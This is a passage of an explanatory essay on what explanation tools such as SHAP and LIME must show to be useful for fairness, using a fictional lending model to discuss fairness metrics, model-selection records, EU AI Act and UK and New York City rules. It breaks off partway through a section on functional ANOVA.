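# What explanation tools must show to be useful for fairness: model selection, tuning and global fairness metrics

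## The two requirements and the ideas behind them

An explanation tool is software that describes how a machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its outputs. The field that builds these tools is called explainable AI, or XAI, and it exists because many accurate models are too complicated for a person to follow. Models are now used in decisions about loans, job interviews and parole, and people worried about discrimination in those decisions have often hoped that explanation tools would expose it.

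*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina, Richardson and Gilbert, 2021) lists nine things an explanation tool should do to be useful for fairness. Seven concern the data or the way the tool presents its results, and the other two concern the model. A tool should show how the selection and optimisation of the model influenced the final model and its performance (the selection requirement), and it should evaluate the model's global performance by some metric of fairness (the metric requirement). Following a single model from the raw records to the finished product helps to show what each requirement involves.

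### A lending model from start to finish

In this fictional example, a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has records of several thousand past loans, each listing the borrower's income, number of missed payments, years at the current address, postcode, and whether the borrower repaid. The records contain no outcomes for people the lender turned away. Alikhademi and colleagues give an example of why this can matter. If a bank owner's prejudice keeps minorities from getting loans, the bank's data will hold too little evidence that they would have repaid.

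The lender splits its records into three parts. A learning algorithm uses the training data to fit the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. The lender uses the validation data to compare fitted models and choose one. It holds back the test data until the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on cases that were not used to build or choose it. If the lender disliked the test result and chose a different model, the test data would in effect have become validation data, and the estimate would tend to overstate the new model's performance.

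Hyperparameters are settings that a person or a search program fixes before training and the algorithm does not learn. Examples are the maximum depth of a decision tree and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. Model selection means choosing one model from candidates that differ in type, settings, data handling or random seed (the number that starts off any random steps in training). The lender tries 60 candidates, including linear scores, random forests and boosted trees, and keeps the boosted-tree model with the highest accuracy on the validation data.

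Software can do much of this work. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) describes hyperparameter optimisation as a search for the settings that minimise a cost function the user specifies, such as the share of wrong predictions. A wider version of this search also chooses the type of algorithm. Anything the cost function leaves out has no effect on the choice. Two of the lender's candidate models could be equally accurate while one rejected far more creditworthy people from a particular group, and the lender's rule would give no reason to prefer the other.

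Deciding which groups to compare is a legal and moral matter. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which unequal treatment is suspect. Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two ethnic groups, A and B, and the lender leaves ethnicity out of the model's inputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because a model can often predict the missing attribute from other features, known as proxies. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, mention postcodes as proxies for race, personality tests for disability and résumé keywords for gender. The lender's data contain postcodes, and years at the current address might also be a proxy if members of group B tend to have moved more recently. Even though the model never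 uses ethnicity, the lender still needs to know which group each person in the test data belongs to in order to compare the groups.

### What SHAP and LIME output

An explanation can be local or global. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single decision, such as why a lender rejected a particular loan application, an example from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A global explanation describes the general patterns in a model, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using this kind to detect bias. Most widely used tools are post-hoc, meaning they compute the explanation after training. The two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, both produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a share of the output.

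*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which breaks an applicant's prediction into a base value, the model's average prediction, plus a contribution from each feature. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, w(x − mean). One of the lender's linear candidate models scores people out of 100. It adds half a point for each thousand of income and 1 point for each year at the address, and subtracts 8 points for each missed payment. The average applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment, has lived at the same address for six years and scores 60. Someone who earns 36,000, has missed two payments and moved two years ago scores 46. SHAP attributes the 14-point difference to income (−2), missed payments (−8) and time at the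 address (−4). In a model with curves and interactions, a feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages over all the orders.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a similar-looking result by a different method. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The output is a short list of features with positive or negative weights, and the user sets its maximum length. For the rejected applicant, the list might give −0.21 for two or more missed payments, −0.09 for under three years at the address, and +0.04 for income above 35,000. These weights describe the model's behaviour near this applicant. A feature can matter a great deal there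 but very little for the model overall, so Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed explaining a set of representative cases to give users some view of the whole model.

Either method can explain any model the lender provides. The output contains no information about the other 59 candidate models or the share of group B that the chosen model approves.

### Three measures of the gap

That share comes from the counts below, which show how the lender's chosen model does on 1,000 people in the test data. The lender knows their outcomes because they all had loans.

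| | Group A (500 people) | Group B (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 280 | 175 |
| Repaid, model rejects | 70 | 75 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 45 | 25 |
| Defaulted, model rejects | 105 | 225 |

Write Ŷ = 1 when the model approves, Y = 1 when the borrower repaid and G for the group. For each group there is a selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G), a true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G), and a false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G). Three group fairness metrics follow from these rates:

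- The demographic parity difference is the difference in selection rates. The model approves 325 of 500 people in group A (0.65) and 200 of 500 in group B (0.40), so the value is 0.25.
- The equal opportunity difference is the difference in true positive rates. Of those who repaid, the model approves 280 of 350 in group A (0.80) and 175 of 250 in group B (0.70), which gives 0.10.
- The equalized odds difference is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. Of those who defaulted, the model approves 45 of 150 in group A (0.30) and 25 of 250 in group B (0.10). That difference, 0.20, exceeds 0.10, so the value is 0.20.

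*Common fairness metrics*, in the user guide to the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest when there are more than two groups. The abbreviation "EOD" is best avoided because some papers use it for equal opportunity and others for equalized odds.

The same model therefore has a fairness gap of 0.25, 0.10 or 0.20, depending on the metric. Accuracy does not reveal any of these gaps. The model is correct for 77% of group A and 80% of group B, so a lender that compared only those figures might conclude that it treated group B better. The equal opportunity difference does not capture the model's leniency towards group A's defaulters, three in ten of whom it would have approved.

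In these records, 70% of group A and 50% of group B repaid. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would approve those same shares, so its demographic parity difference would be 0.20, while the other two metrics would be zero. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity. On the opposing view, which Fairlearn describes along with its assumptions, demographic parity may be the right measure when the records represent the world poorly, or when they accurately represent an unjust world. The table can't show which of these applies to group B.

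### The wording of the two requirements

Alikhademi and colleagues arranged their rubric in three areas, following the stages at which they thought unfairness could get in or escape notice.

| Area | What the tool should do |
|---|---|
| Biased data | Identify imbalances from over- or under-sampling |
| | Identify the attributes with most influence on local and global decisions |
| | Identify data-processing problems that affected the final model |
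| | Consider how attributes the user marks as sensitive affect performance |
| Selection and creation of the model | Show the influence of model selection and optimisation |
| | Evaluate global performance with some metric of fairness |
| Presentation of results | Identify the target audience and its expectations |
| | Present explanations well enough for that audience to gain insight and improve the model |
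| | Provide a variety of explanation types |

The paper's first requirement is that a tool should "highlight influences from model selection and optimization that impacted the final algorithm" and its performance. The second is that it should consider "some metric of fairness in evaluating the global performance" of that algorithm. The results table shortens these to "Model-Specific influences" and "Accuracy equity". The second label is narrower than the requirement, because demographic parity difference is a fairness metric that does not measure accuracy. None of the four tools examined met the first requirement, and one met the second.

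The argument for the selection requirement begins with differences between model families. Alikhademi and colleagues say that regression treats each variable separately and so loses the relationships between variables. This is true of a plain regression, but the claim is too strong in general because a modeller can add combined terms by hand. They add that some families cope better than others with data that suffer from selection bias. They also question using supervised learning, which treats the recorded labels as correct, by default wherever labels exist. For the lender, this means that a gap between groups A and B might be partly due to the use of boosted trees, and might shrink or grow under a linear score.

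The paper takes these points from earlier literature without testing them. Its own regression and random forest models used default settings, so there was no tuning to explain. Weerts and colleagues review studies that offer stronger support. In one, different types of algorithm occupied distinct regions on a plot of fairness against predictive performance. Another found that stronger regularisation often gave fairer results. A lender that chooses an algorithm and a regularisation strength therefore also affects its fairness gap, even if it doesn't measure that gap.

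A further reason is that people choose both the function that training minimises and the metric used to compare candidate models. Alikhademi and colleagues observe that the evaluation metric may reflect what stakeholders want, such as more profit or less risk from clients. This choice can affect who gets a loan. Suppose a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns. Approving someone who will repay with probability p is then profitable on average only if p > 5(1 − p), or p is above about 83%. A lender that wants the most correct predictions approves everyone above 50%. Switching from accuracy to profit therefore denies loans to everyone between the two thresholds, and if a larger share of group B than of group A falls there, the demographic parity difference widens. A SHAP chart of the resulting model would not show that anyone had made this choice.

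As for the metric requirement, Alikhademi and colleagues compare failing to check fairness with training a model without a penalty against overfitting. In both cases, a defect gets through because nothing in the process tests for it. They hold that the best metric depends largely on the situation, so the user should be able to select one, and they leave open whether it should compare groups or individuals. This seems right, but it lets the lender in the example report 0.10 and omit 0.25, and a tool that allowed this would still meet the requirement. Weerts and colleagues worry similarly about software that searches for fair models. They want its developers to avoid "fairness-washing" and build systems that push users to scrutinise a model beyond its metric scores.

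Both requirements are loosely worded. A single printed number would satisfy the metric requirement, and the selection requirement does not specify what form the "influences" should take or how precise they should be. The recommendations at the end of the paper are a little more definite. They call for tools that evaluate whether the type of model suits the data and let users compare the distributions of predictions for subgroups with each other and with that of the whole data set.

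### Why explanation was supposed to help

Explanations are useful for checking fairness because fairness is hard to measure fully. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that some of the things people want from a model cannot be completely quantified. Nobody can list every confounding factor that might make a credit-scoring system discriminatory, and a person's idea of a fair loan decision may be too abstract to write into the system. When the formal problem statement is incomplete in this way, people inspect the reasoning instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim also noted that parts of the fairness and privacy literature had already formalised their criteria, and that research there had flourished without any need for interpretability. They guessed that the kind of explanation people need would depend on which part of the problem statement is incomplete. One part they named was the training algorithm, which comes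 close to the selection requirement of four years later.

Hardt and colleagues give a more exact reason, which is that their metrics are "oblivious". They depend only on the predictions, the true outcomes and the protected attribute, and not on the features or how the model was built. Two lending models could both produce the table above, with the same three differences, even if one relied on missed payments and the other on postcodes that stand in for ethnicity. The paper proves more generally that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that people might well judge differently. An explanation of the features might distinguish such models, though low attribution to a protected attribute does not by itself show that groups fare equally.

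Ribeiro and colleagues gave an early demonstration that explanations can reveal problems a validation score misses. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Before the rubric existed, they recommended using explanations to help choose between competing models. Their explanations were meant to inform the choice, whereas a tool that meets the selection requirement must explain a choice already made and its effects.

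From beginnings like these the expectations grew. Fragkathoulas and colleagues sort the work on explanations for fairness into three uses: building better fairness metrics, understanding the causes of unfairness, and designing ways to reduce it. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, set out to examine what researchers had actually been claiming. Their database search, as of September 2022, turned up 1,003 records, which they filtered to 122 articles. They then followed citations backwards and forwards until nothing new appeared, and ended with 175 articles published from 2016 onwards. By coding the statements in these articles they arrived at seven typical claims. According to the literature, explainable AI

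1. helps to achieve fairness in some general, unspecified sense;
2. enables people to report on formal fairness, the kind that a metric can express;
3. enables people to analyse the sources of formal unfairness;
4. enables people to reduce formal unfairness;
5. informs human judgment of fairness;
6. improves people's perception of fairness;
7. enables people to put their own, subjective notions of fairness into practice.

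The metric requirement goes with the claim about reporting, and the selection requirement is one way to take the claim about sources seriously. Deck and colleagues quote the rubric paper as criticism of both claims, citing its finding that prominent tools lack the features they would need.

Deck and colleagues find the literature too optimistic. Many claims are vague. Some authors call explainability a precondition of fairness and others treat it as a guarantee, yet anyone can compute approval rates by group without explaining the model, and people can still find a fully transparent model unfair. Many claims also lack a moral argument. Articles often treat any reliance on a protected attribute as unfair without giving a reason. Deck and colleagues respond with the example of college admission tests. Because some families can pay for training and retakes, the same score may predict different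 things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may then be fairer. Other claims exceed what the methods can do. Deck and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP provide little information about how a model makes decisions, and that an ill-intentioned developer can manipulate them to produce innocent-looking explanations for an unfair model.

The evidence for the claims is also uneven. Of the 175 articles, 84 evaluated a method or framework on data and 76 were conceptual, with some overlap. Only 29 studied human participants, although several of the seven claims are about what people will perceive, judge or do. Deck and colleagues ask anyone who claims a fairness benefit to state which explanation method it comes from, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and for whom. The rubric only partly meets that standard. It lists features a tool should have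 and requires attention to the audience, but it lets the user choose the kind of fairness and leaves largely unspecified how the explanations would serve it.

Later research has not restored the earlier confidence, but it has made the picture more specific. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, has the most encouraging results on detecting bias. It reports that the best attribution methods generally tracked how unfair individual predictions were, and that a method's faithfulness to the model did not determine how well it did so. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, maintains that post-hoc methods that can only query a model cannot reliably certify that it is fair. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, puts the metric requirement into practice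 by charting a model's global bias under a selected fairness definition alongside each feature's contribution to it. Participants who helped to develop the chart understood the direction and size of the bias well enough, but struggled with the pop-up text about its real-world consequences.

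## What has to be recorded about selection and tuning, and who may see it

SHAP and LIME explain a loan decision using the finished model and some data to run through it. They don't use the lender's notes on the other 59 candidate models, which limits what a post-hoc explanation can show about selection and tuning. A better method of the same kind would have the same limit.

### Same model, different history

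In this argument, f is the finished model, D is the data and E(f, D) is the explanation. The model's history, h, is which candidates the team trained, with what settings, and how it chose between them. The argument has four steps.

1. A post-hoc tool computes E from f and D, so the history affects the explanation only through the model and the data.
2. Two different histories, h₁ and h₂, can end in the same f.
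3. If the tool runs the same D through f, it produces the same explanation for both histories. (LIME samples at random, so two runs can differ slightly, but they would differ just as much if the history were the same.)
4. Nobody can therefore use the explanation alone to answer a question whose answer depends on which history took place.

Suppose Team One picks its settings from experience and trains a single boosted-tree model. Team Two trains 200 models on the same data and keeps the one that makes the most profit on the validation data. That model happens to have the same settings and random seed as Team One's. The two teams therefore have identical trees, and their SHAP charts and fairness gaps are the same.

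The two teams have different reasons for using this model, though. Team Two chose it over 199 others because it was the most profitable, and may have rejected one that earned almost as much with half the gap. Team One had no other models to reject, so its failing, if it has one, is that it didn't look for any.

The teams' validation scores are also not equally reliable. Suppose all 200 models were equally profitable, and each validation score had an independent, normally distributed error. The model with the best score would on average appear about 2.7 standard deviations better than it was. Real candidates are scored on the same validation data, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller, but it doesn't vanish. A team that keeps the model with the smallest fairness gap out of many will underestimate the gap for the same reason. Measuring profit and the fairness gap on test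 data that nobody used to choose the model would correct both estimates, but nobody can tell from the model alone whether this was done.

Some of the history survives in the finished model. Anyone who can open the file can see that it contains boosted trees, count them and measure their depth. If many branches stop at exactly four levels, the team probably set the maximum depth to four. A reader who also has the training data and knows the training loss L can work out some settings exactly. For example, in a regression with the common penalty λ‖w‖², the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel out at the fitted weights w, so ∇L(w) + 2λw = 0. The reader can solve this for λ, the regularisation strength, but still won't learn which other values the team tried or why it preferred this one.

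Alikhademi and colleagues similarly concede that a tool cannot determine how the data was collected, although it can reveal imbalances if it has the raw and processed versions. The same limit applies just as strongly to model selection, though they do not say so. Describing the finished model more accurately would not have helped the four tools they compared meet the selection requirement, because for that a tool needs a record of the selection or enough information to run it again.

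### What goes into a selection record

The contents of the record follow from the questions that the finished model leaves open.

**Candidates and search space.** The record needs to include both the search space, which is the range of model types and settings open to the search, and the candidates, which are the models the team actually trained. If the candidates include no shallow trees, the search space shows whether the team ruled them out or the search never reached them. The list of candidates should also include failed and abandoned runs. In *Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow*, a 2019 call for research, Harrison, Hanson and Ur warn that a data scientist could make the chosen model look good by picking bad models to display next to it. Software that logs every run automatically makes this harder.

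**Objective.** The record should name both the function that training minimised and the score the team used to compare candidates.

**Data splits and seeds.** A reviewer needs to know how the team prepared the data, which rows went into each split, and which seeds it used. With these and the settings, the reviewer can retrain a candidate and check its scores. This is a good test of the recorded runs, but it can't detect a run that somebody left out.

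**Scores per group.** Counts are more useful here than a finished metric. Anyone who knows the size of each group and how many repayers and defaulters were approved in it can calculate all three metrics defined earlier, or one the team never considered. The record should also name the groups. Harrison and colleagues point out that a data scientist who compares races but not income groups or disabled people has implicitly decided that only race matters here.

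The recorded counts apply to only one decision threshold. If a team also keeps each candidate model's predicted probabilities, a reviewer can try other thresholds, but keeping them somewhat reduces the privacy of the people in the data.

**Selection rule.** The date of the rule matters as much as its wording, because a rule fixed before the team sees any scores limits its choice, while one written afterwards may justify a decision made on other grounds. If the rule includes a fairness condition, it needs a number, since an entry that reads "passed fairness check" is almost useless. Harrison and colleagues mention one suggested value, an 80% ratio between groups' selection rates, based on US employment guidance. They warn that a model can meet it and still be unfair, and that courts have sometimes found differences of 1% sufficient for a discrimination claim.

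The record should state who made each selection or tuning choice and why, so that someone can answer for it. A reason recorded at the time is better evidence than one reconstructed after a complaint.

The lender's record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 6,000 past loans: 4,000 training, 1,000 validation, 1,000 test. Row lists on file. No outcomes for rejected applicants |
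| Preparation | Median income filled in where missing. Ethnicity not an input |
| Search space | Linear scores, regularisation 0.001 to 10; random forests, 100 to 500 trees, depth 4 to 16; boosted trees, 100 to 600 trees, depth 2 to 8 |
| Candidates | 60: 12 linear scores, 20 random forests, 28 boosted-tree models. No abandoned runs |
| Seeds | 7 for the data split; 1 to 60 for training |
| Training objective | Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily |
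| Comparison score | Accuracy on the validation data |
| Threshold | Approve at a predicted repayment probability of 0.50 or more, for every candidate and group |
| Selection rule | Highest validation accuracy. Fixed on 2 March, before the search |
| Groups compared | Ethnic groups A and B. No comparison by sex or age |
| Choice | No. 47: boosted trees, 300 trees, depth 4 |
| Decision | Head of credit modelling, 16 March. Reason given: most accurate. First look at group scores: 20 March |
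| Test result | One test, after the choice. Accuracy 78.5%, equal opportunity difference 0.10 |

A second table would hold the validation counts for all 60 candidates. Three of its rows are enough to show the use of it.

| Candidate | Repayers approved, A (of 350) | Repayers approved, B (of 250) | Defaulters approved, A (of 150) | Defaulters approved, B (of 250) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
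| No. 47, boosted trees (chosen) | 284 | 177 | 44 | 22 | 79.5% |
| No. 31, random forest | 276 | 190 | 39 | 34 | 79.3% |
| No. 9, linear score | 270 | 185 | 48 | 37 | 77.0% |

No. 47 made two more correct predictions in a thousand than no. 31. On the same data, its equal opportunity difference was 0.10, compared with 0.03 for no. 31. No. 31 would have approved 13 more of group B's repayers and 8 fewer of group A's. A difference of two predictions could easily be due to chance, and chance may also explain part of the difference between the two equal opportunity figures. But nobody could have made this comparison by studying no. 47 alone. The dates also show that the lender looked at the group scores four days after choosing no. 47, so the scores can't have influenced its choice.

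### Is this explanation or only documentation?

A developer of explanation tools could fairly object that all this is record-keeping, which is somebody else's job. The rubric paper's definition of an explanation supports the objection. Alikhademi and colleagues define it as a full and accurate account of how a model arrived at its output. The 59 rejected candidates played no part in producing any output, so the lender's record is not an explanation under this definition. The rubric therefore requires tools to show something that its own paper's definition leaves out.

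In *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*, Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024) distinguish two conceptions of explainable AI. The narrow one covers only a system's inner workings, while the broad one covers any information that helps people understand some aspect of the system, including the organisation and society around it. They adopt the broad one, partly because the narrow one excludes documents that clearly help. Their examples include model cards, which are short standard documents describing a model's intended uses and performance, with performance often broken down by group.

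They also note that the usual explanation methods do not show the values and motives that guided a model's development. For this they cite Loi and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that organisations practise "design publicity" by making public the goal they designed an algorithm to serve and how they translated that goal into an objective a machine could optimise. The lender would have to disclose that it translated "good lending" into "highest accuracy on past loans". A selection record overlaps with model cards and design publicity but differs from both, because a model card need not include that disclosure and design publicity need not include a list of candidate models.

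The lifecycle in the same paper has eight stages, from formulating the problem to using the system. Deck and colleagues place the choice of algorithm under model construction and parameter tuning under model evaluation. Across all stages they ask for "informational fairness", meaning truthful, understandable and relevant information about everything else done for fairness. The selection requirement fits under informational fairness. Their mapping is conceptual, and they do not test whether people who receive this information judge a model any better.

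In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) divide explanation into six components: data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and the channel of communication. They say most existing work deals with model output. A selection record belongs mainly to the analysis set-up and the learning process. They list 112 questions that users might ask, and propose an AI agent, built on a language model, that turns technical material into answers suited to each user, though the agent would still need the selection record.

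The broad conception's drawback is that it excludes very little. An advertisement that helped customers understand a loan product would arguably qualify. The objection also seems right about raw logs, since a rejected applicant who received 60 rows of counts would not have received an explanation. The record becomes an explanation when somebody uses it to answer why the lender used this model and not another.

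Harrison and colleagues give an example of the difference. An insurer tells a customer that he is a high risk because he is male, aged 18 to 22, and born in April. He now knows which facts counted against him, but not why the insurer considered his birth month. A better explanation would add that the data scientist included birth month because doing so made accuracy equal for men and women, compared with otherwise similar models. Nobody could give that explanation without a record of the other models.

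Harrison and colleagues apply the same thinking to COMPAS, a score that US judges have used to assess a defendant's risk of committing more crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged African-American defendants more often than white ones. Northpointe, which designed COMPAS, replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The researchers imagine Northpointe choosing between two models, one with equal accuracy but unequal false positive rates, and the other with equal false positive rates but unequal accuracy. They stress that the second model is hypothetical. The public doesn't know which models Northpointe compared or why it settled on equal accuracy, and nobody could learn either from studying COMPAS scores.

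Harrison and colleagues found no earlier work on justifying fairness-related choices between models. Google's What-If Tool let a data scientist explore the effects of tuning, but did not present outsiders with a set of alternatives. Aequitas, an auditing tool, reported on a single model. The demonstrations of IBM's AI Fairness 360 compared a model before and after one correction, but did not compare corrections with each other. Harrison and colleagues wanted visual comparisons of competing models, studies of what the public thinks about the trade-offs, and standard ways to document the choice. They also wanted the documents to be public and clear enough for people without technical training, so that outsiders could find mistakes. So far, the law has given outsiders less access than that.

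### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. To keep the roles separate, suppose the lender also sells its model to a small bank.

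As of December 2026, the main duties do not yet bind either of them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The delay is largely due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by that October.

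Under the Omnibus, the Act also exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private lender that launched a system in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never have to produce the documents described below.

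The authority can see the technical documentation that a provider must draw up. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which come closer to a record of model selection than anything else in the Act.

| Item in the selection record | Nearest item in Annex IV |
|---|---|
| Candidates and search space | The steps of development, and key design choices with their rationale |
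| Objective | What the system is designed to optimise for |
| Data splits and seeds | Where the data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned them, and the main characteristics of the validation and test data |
| Scores per group | Accuracy for specific groups, and metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts |
| Threshold | The "main classification choices", which may or may not include it |
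| Selection rule | Certain trade-offs, and why the performance metrics are appropriate |
| Who decided, and why | Test reports with a date and signature, and the rationale for design choices |

Annex IV partly covers both of the rubric's requirements. A provider has to record what it optimised for and measure discriminatory impacts in some way. Annex IV does not name a fairness metric, so the lender in the example could choose between 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20 much as it could under the rubric.

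The largest gap is in the first row. Annex IV does not expressly require the provider to list rejected candidates or their scores. The provider must include "test logs and all test reports", which a strict authority might read to cover every candidate, but the wording concerns the testing of "the AI system", so it seems more natural to read it as excluding rejected candidates. The provider must describe trade-offs only in the technical solutions it adopted to comply with the Act's requirements, so a choice between profit and a fairness gap may fall outside this duty. The provider must also state the computing resources it used for development, training and testing, and an investigator could question a figure far too large for the reported number of runs.

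The Omnibus lets smaller companies give less detail by using a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. This option now extends to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million. Many lenders would fit within those limits, so it will matter a good deal whether the form has room for design choices and group results.

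The Act does not make this documentation public. The main outsiders who can read it are market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. The European Commission's *Article 74* page summarises their powers. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as their tasks require. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can also request the documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must pass it on or get it from the provider or deployer. An equality body investigating a complaint from group B could then read the lender's stated reasons for its design. This only works where a member state has appointed its market surveillance authorities, and the Future of Privacy Forum reported after the Omnibus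 appeared that several had not yet done so.

**What the deployer can see.** The small bank gets instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must include the system's accuracy and the metrics behind that figure, the known circumstances that could put fundamental rights at risk, and any information the deployer needs to interpret the output. They must also include performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The bank will therefore learn the 78.5% accuracy figure. It should also learn how the model does for groups A and B, although a reluctant seller could argue that including those results isn't appropriate. The article doesn't give the bank a right to the selection rule or the list of candidates. A buyer that wants them would do well to require them in the contract.

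A rejected applicant can seek an explanation from the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant from group B could learn that a model had scored her and that her missed payments weighed heavily. A local explanation from SHAP or LIME could supply much of this. She would not learn the approval rates for the two groups, or that the lender had trained another model with a smaller gap between them.

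BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, complains that people facing opaque algorithms can't tell whether a decision was fair. Challenging a decision as discriminatory seems to require more than the text of Article 86 provides. Discrimination usually involves comparison with other people, and the article covers a decision about one person.

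It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual that predates the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. Article 86 is outside the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed, so that date did not change. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. One could argue that the right is in force but has nothing to apply to until December 2027, or that systems listed in Annex III already count as high-risk. In the meantime, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

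The Omnibus also affects how a lender can fill in the record. To count approvals by ethnicity, the lender needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data. The new Article 4a, which already applies, allows a provider or deployer to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, no other party has access, and it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The deletion requirement is a further reason to store counts per group for every candidate model while the data are still available. An organisation that kept only the winning model could not reconstruct the comparison later.

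### UK guidance and New York City's audit law

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published the non-binding guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance describes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. It also distinguishes process explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using a system, from outcome explanations, which concern the result in a particular case.

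A fairness explanation covers both process and outcome. The organisation explains what it did during design and use to keep decisions unbiased, including how it chose and applied a fairness measure. It also explains whether the system treated the person affected equitably compared with others. The intended audience includes that person, who would therefore learn more about how the model was made than Article 86 offers. The regulator can ask for the supporting documents. But the guidance doesn't call for the scores of rejected candidate models, so an organisation could describe a careful process in general terms without mentioning them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed the UK's rules on automated decisions, so the 2020 guidance should be checked against the newer law.

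New York City took almost the opposite approach. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions, but not lending. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It must also publish a summary of the audit results on its website, where the authority, the people affected and anyone else can see the results by group.

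The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both combined. If the lender's test figures came from a hiring tool, the ratio for group B would be 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62. These audits meet the metric requirement more openly than anything in the EU's Act. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit covers only the tool in use. An employer could publish the 0.62, keep using the tool, and never mention that a rejected candidate model like no. 31 had reached 0.71 on the validation data.

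## Tracing a fairness gap to design and tuning choices

The lender's selection record shows that candidate no. 31 had a much smaller fairness gap than no. 47, the model the lender chose, but it doesn't show why. No. 31 is a random forest and no. 47 is made of boosted trees. They also have different random seeds and probably different numbers and depths of trees. Any of these differences could be the reason. To find out, the team has to vary the choices, train a model for each combination and compare the results. Because the team sets every choice, this is an experiment, and a large, repeatable difference between combinations is an effect of the choices.

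### Splitting up the variance

Functional ANOVA (ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance") is a common way to summarise such an experiment. It splits the variance of a score into shares due to each choice and to combinations of choices. Suppose the lender trains boosted trees with weak and with strong regularisation, and tries two approval thresholds, A and B, on each model. It gets these equalized odds differences:

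| | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Threshold B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The method writes each gap y as a sum of four terms, where r is the regularisation and t is the threshold:

y(r, t) = m + f(r) + g(t) + h(r, t)

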